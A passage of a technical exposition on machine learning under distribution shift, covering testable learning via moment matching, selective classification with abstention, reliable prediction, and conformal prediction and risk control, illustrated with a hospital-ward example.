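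This method fails if the boundary can be anywhere. When the boundary is four standard deviations from the centre, only about 3 in 100,000 source patients are beyond it. About three quarters of samples of 10,000 patients then contain only one label, and such a sample gives no indication of the boundary's direction. Many of the ward's patients could still be beyond it. Klivans and colleagues therefore treat two cases separately. If both labels appear in a large enough source sample, the learner locates the boundary accurately and uses the method above. Otherwise, it predicts the common label for everybody and checks that few target patients can be far from the centre in any direction.

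This check uses moments, which are averages of products of the measurements, such as the average of x₁² or of x₁x₂³. For a standard Gaussian, the average fourth power in any direction is 3. If this is also true in the ward, Markov's inequality implies that at most 3/4⁴ of its patients, or 1.2 per cent, are more than four standard deviations out in that direction. The corresponding bound is 6.3 per cent using the second moment and 0.16 per cent using the eighth. Moments up to a degree of order ln(1/ε) are enough. With 20 measurements, there are about 10,600 moments up to degree 4 and 3.1 million up to degree 8.

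### Matching moments for other classes

A learner can also use moments to certify more complicated classifiers. It rejects if any target moment up to some degree differs noticeably from the source's. Otherwise it uses least squares to fit a polynomial p to the source patients' labels, coded as −1 and +1, and predicts the sign of p.

This works if every classifier f in the class has two sandwiching polynomials, p_down and p_up, such that p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up at every input and the average of (p_up − p_down)² is small under the source distribution.

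1. On the source, p is close to f and f is close to p_down. The average of (p − p_down)² is therefore small.
2. Both (p − p_down)² and (p_up − p_down)² are polynomials, so their averages depend only on moments. If the moments match, both averages are also small on the target.
3. Since f lies between p_down and p_up at every target input, p must be close to f there too.
4. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, (p − f)² is at least 1, so the target risk is at most the average of (p − f)².

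A polynomial that is close to f only on average under the source would not be enough, because it could be far from f at inputs that are rare in the source but common in the ward.

The table gives Klivans and colleagues' running times without the constants in the exponents. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its size s is the number of possible endpoints.

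| Class | Source inputs | Label noise allowed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the centre | Gaussian | yes | polynomial in k and 1/ε |
| Any flat boundary | Gaussian | no | k^(ln(1/ε)) |
| Any flat boundary | Gaussian | yes | k^(1/ε²), with logarithms in the exponent |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform yes-or-no features | yes | k^(ln(s/ε)) |

With label noise, the moment-matching theorem guarantees a target risk of at most 32J + ε. If J is 0.05, this is above 1.

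### When testing is harder than learning

Some classes are much harder to learn with such a test than without one. A rule on k yes-or-no features is monotone if adding a feature never changes its prediction from 1 to 0. Klivans and colleagues prove that for ε and δ of at most 0.1 and large k, a TDS learner for monotone rules needs at least 2^(0.04k) examples from either the source or the target. For k = 1,000 this is about 10¹². Learning monotone rules without the test takes time of order 2^√k, up to logarithms in the exponent. The same lower bound holds for convex sets with Gaussian inputs.

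The task is difficult partly because one random input almost never has all the features of another. The labels in a moderate sample therefore rarely determine a new input's label. If the target is a random collection of inputs, its samples look like the source's until inputs start to repeat, and a monotone rule could label almost all of the collection in any way.

Even for a single flat boundary, a running time of k^(ln(1/ε)) is close to optimal for statistical-query algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves this with a target distribution that is Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one. In that direction, its moments match a Gaussian's up to some degree, but a noticeable share of patients are far from the centre. A polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm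 cannot reliably find the hidden direction, so it cannot rule out that a distant boundary gives those patients the rare label. If each label makes up at least a share ε of the source, a single flat boundary no longer causes this problem, but rules that combine two flat boundaries still do.

### Testing one classifier at a time

The distance D compares all pairs of classifiers, but the hospital only needs to know about the one it plans to use. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, fix the learned classifier ĥ and consider only classifiers f in some neighbourhood of it. Their localised discrepancy is the largest amount by which

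Q(ĥ ≠ f) − P(ĥ ≠ f)

can exceed zero within that neighbourhood. If the correct classifier is in the neighbourhood and the discrepancy is small, the target risk is only slightly higher than the source risk. A smaller neighbourhood makes the test easier, but then the learner has to get closer to the correct classifier.

For classes with sandwiching polynomials, the neighbourhood can be the whole class. The test splits patients by the label ĥ gives them and compares each group's moments between source and target. In the +1 group f is at least p_down, and in the −1 group it is at most p_up. These inequalities bound the disagreement between ĥ and f without squaring, so only the average of p_up − p_down needs to be small, not the average of its square. More classes have low-degree polynomials with this weaker property. The target risk is then at most about the source risk of ĥ plus J, which is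 the discrepancy bound with D close to zero. In the concept-shift table, this bound is 0.16 + 0.33 = 0.49.

Training and testing are separate, so a developer with a large computer could train the classifier and each hospital could test it on its own patients. For classifiers built from several flat boundaries, the test runs in polynomial time and only has to check whether too many target patients fall near the learned boundaries.

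### Rejecting harmless shifts

Completeness only requires a test to accept when the two input distributions are equal, so a valid test may reject a ward where the classifier would work well. Moment tests are especially sensitive to rare extreme values. If one patient in 10,000 has a measurement 20 standard deviations from the centre, the measurement's average fourth power rises from 3 to about 19, but the classifier's risk rises by at most 0.0001.

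*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives learners that accept whenever the total-variation distance between the source and target inputs is at most a constant times ε. The method removes outliers before testing. It searches for a squared polynomial p² whose average is much larger on the target than on the source. If one exists, almost all target patients above some value of p² are outliers, so the method removes everyone above that value and searches again. In the example, it could remove patients more than six standard deviations out, where a Gaussian source has almost nobody. Among the remaining patients, the average of every p² is at most a fixed multiple of its source average, and the proof can use this weaker condition instead of exact moment matching.

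A tester that tolerates only small distances may reject a harmless shift. If all the ward's patients are far from the boundary and on the correct sides of it, the classifier makes no errors, but the total-variation distance may still be close to 1. Some of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' testers accept such wards. These testers are guaranteed to accept any target in a broad family of distributions that are neither too spread out nor too concentrated near any boundary. The family includes some distributions with several peaks or heavy tails.

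### Declining to predict for individual patients

Rejecting a whole ward because some of its patients are unfamiliar can be wasteful. A selective classifier instead predicts for some patients and abstains on others. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study this approach for arbitrary source and target distributions, when some classifier in the class gives the correct label everywhere. They bound two quantities:

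- the probability that a target patient receives a wrong prediction,
- the probability that the classifier abstains on a source patient.

The guarantees do not directly bound the abstention rate on the target, because if all the target patients are unfamiliar, the classifier should abstain on all of them. That rate is at most the abstention rate on the source plus the total-variation distance between the two distributions. The target error rate counts errors as a share of all target patients, including those on whom the classifier abstains. A classifier that abstains on 90 per cent of target patients and mislabels 5 per cent therefore meets an error limit of 0.05, even though half of its predictions are wrong.

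The Rejectron algorithm first fits a classifier h to the source data by ERM. It then looks for another classifier c that agrees with h on every source patient but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target patients not yet rejected. If it finds one, it abstains wherever c and h disagree, then searches again. The learner can run each search with ERM by reversing h's labels on the target patients and giving the source patients a large weight.

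1. The correct classifier agrees with h on every source patient. If h still mislabelled more than a share ε of the target patients, the correct classifier would be a valid choice of c. The algorithm would therefore continue.
2. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the target patients, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The rejected region depends on h and at most 1/ε other classifiers, and it contains none of the n source patients. By a VC argument, its source probability is of order d/(εn), up to logarithms.
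3. Setting ε equal to d/(εn) gives √(d/n) for both quantities.

With n source and n target examples, the theorem guarantees an abstention rate of at most E on the source and an error rate of at most 2E on the target, where

E = √( 8d ln(2n)/n ) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For thresholds, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, E is 0.094. For d = 10 it is 0.29, and it falls to 0.034 with a million examples of each kind.

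Without shift, the rate in the realisable case would be about d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled target data. To see why, suppose each classifier predicts 1 for patients from one of 100 villages and 0 for everyone else. Each village accounts for one in 10,000 source patients, and the new ward's patients come only from these villages, in equal numbers. A sample of 10,000 source patients misses about 37 villages. If the correct village is among them, the learner can predict 0 for all 37 and mislabel 1 per cent of the ward, or abstain on all 37 and reject 0.37 per cent of source patients. Both figures are of order √(d/n), which is 0.01. On the source, predicting 0 for everybody has a risk of only 0.0001.

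Rejectron also works against an adversary who sees h and then chooses the test inputs. The adversary can find a single error and repeat it thousands of times, which would defeat any abstention rule chosen before seeing the test data. Rejectron can detect the resulting cluster, but it needs a large batch of test inputs before it decides. A hospital that must act on each patient immediately could only use it to review the day's decisions afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstentions may fall mostly on one group of people, and they advise collecting more diverse training data when this happens.

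The guarantee is much weaker when labels are noisy. If the best classifier has an error rate of up to r on both source and target, no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates sum to less than order √r. For r = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.1, ignoring constants.

Rejectron runs ERM repeatedly, which is intractable for many classes. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient selective learners for several classes, including flat boundaries with Gaussian source inputs, by abstaining on the outliers their method removes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, a preprint by Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), gives a method that removes outliers separately from the patients the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. This again allows the weaker sandwiching condition. For rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or …" with s terms and uniform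 yes-or-no features, the running time falls from about k^√s to k^(ln² s). For a million terms, the exponents are about 1,000 and 190, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the improvement is theoretical.

### Guarantees for a single prediction

Selective classification limits the overall error rate, but an individual prediction may still be wrong. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes learners that guarantee that individual predictions are correct, again assuming that some classifier in the class is always right. The learner considers every classifier that fits the training data perfectly. Where they all agree, their prediction must be correct, and elsewhere the learner abstains.

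Suppose the highest training reading with label 1 is 89.7 and the lowest with label 0 is 90.2. All thresholds that fit the data agree outside this gap, so a patient with a reading of 85 certainly has label 1, whichever ward they come from. This guarantee has no failure probability. The sample and the target distribution affect only how often the learner abstains. If 10,000 source readings are spread evenly between 80 and 100, the gap is about 0.004 wide on average, and the learner would abstain on about 0.2 per cent of patients in a ward whose readings are spread evenly from 89 to 91.

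The learner can also output how much an adversary could have changed a reading without making the prediction wrong. If the recorded reading is 85, the original reading also had label 1 as long as an adversary changed it by less than 4.7, because every reading within that distance is below 89.7. Balcan and colleagues call this distance the reliability radius and prove that no learner with the same guarantee can output a larger one. Some classifier that fits all the data would assign a different label to a reading within any larger radius.

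A classifier that predicts only when it is certain may abstain often. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that learning rectangles with no errors and few abstentions requires exponentially many examples, even with uniform inputs and no shift. For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues bound how much of the target distribution the guarantee covers when the source and target distributions are both log-concave, a family that includes Gaussians.

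### Prediction sets and controlled loss

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the class of classifiers. It outputs a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The usual version takes any fitted classifier and a separate calibration sample. Each calibration patient gets a score that is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. With 999 calibration patients and a target coverage of 90 per cent, the hospital uses the 900th lowest score as its cut-off. A new patient's set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

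The guarantee requires only that the 1,000 patients be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with i.i.d. data. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it is within the cut-off with probability at least 0.9, averaged over calibration samples and patients. This coverage is little evidence of the classifier's quality, because a classifier that guesses at random can reach 90 per cent coverage by usually giving both labels.

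Under covariate shift, coverage can fall sharply. In the earlier example with two age groups, suppose the cut-off covers 95 per cent of younger patients and 45 per cent of older ones. Coverage is then 90 per cent on the source, where nine tenths of patients are younger, but only 50 per cent in the ward, where nine tenths are older.

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) restored the guarantee with density-ratio weights, which are again 1/9 for younger patients and 9 for older ones. With 900 younger and 99 older calibration patients, and one new older patient, the total weight is 100 + 891 + 9 = 1,000. The cut-off is now the lowest score at or below which the calibration patients' weights sum to at least 900. If the weights are correct, coverage in the ward is again at least 90 per cent. If the new patient's own weight were above about 110, the calibration patients would make up less than 90 per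 cent of the total weight, and the prediction set would have to contain both labels.

Conformal risk control replaces coverage with another bounded loss. Suppose the hospital flags patients whose estimated risk is above a cut-off, and the loss is 1 for each unflagged patient who needs intensive care and 0 otherwise. Lowering the cut-off never increases this loss. To keep the expected loss at 0.05 or below with 999 calibration patients, the hospital lowers the cut-off until it misses at most 49 of them. The rule adds one miss to allow for the new patient, which gives (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05.

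The standard guarantee can fail if the loss also counts false alarms, because lowering the cut-off then reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, a preprint, consider m possible cut-offs and i.i.d. data. If the last cut-off on the list has an expected loss within the target level, the expected loss of the chosen one exceeds that level by at most

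√( ln(2m)/(2n) ) + 1/( 2√(2n ln(2m)) )

for losses between 0 and 1. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the cut-offs. For m = 100 and n = 10,000, the excess is at most 0.018. To keep the expected loss at 0.10, the hospital could therefore aim for 0.082, provided the last cut-off also meets this stricter level. Aldirawi and colleagues show that for this selection rule, an excess of order √((ln m)/n) is sometimes unavoidable.

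They extend the method to distribution shift with importance weights, so the hospital again needs the density ratio. These results bound the miscoverage or loss of one calibrated procedure, not its excess risk. A procedure can meet a loss limit of 0.10 in the new ward even if another classifier in the same class would have a loss of 0.02 there.
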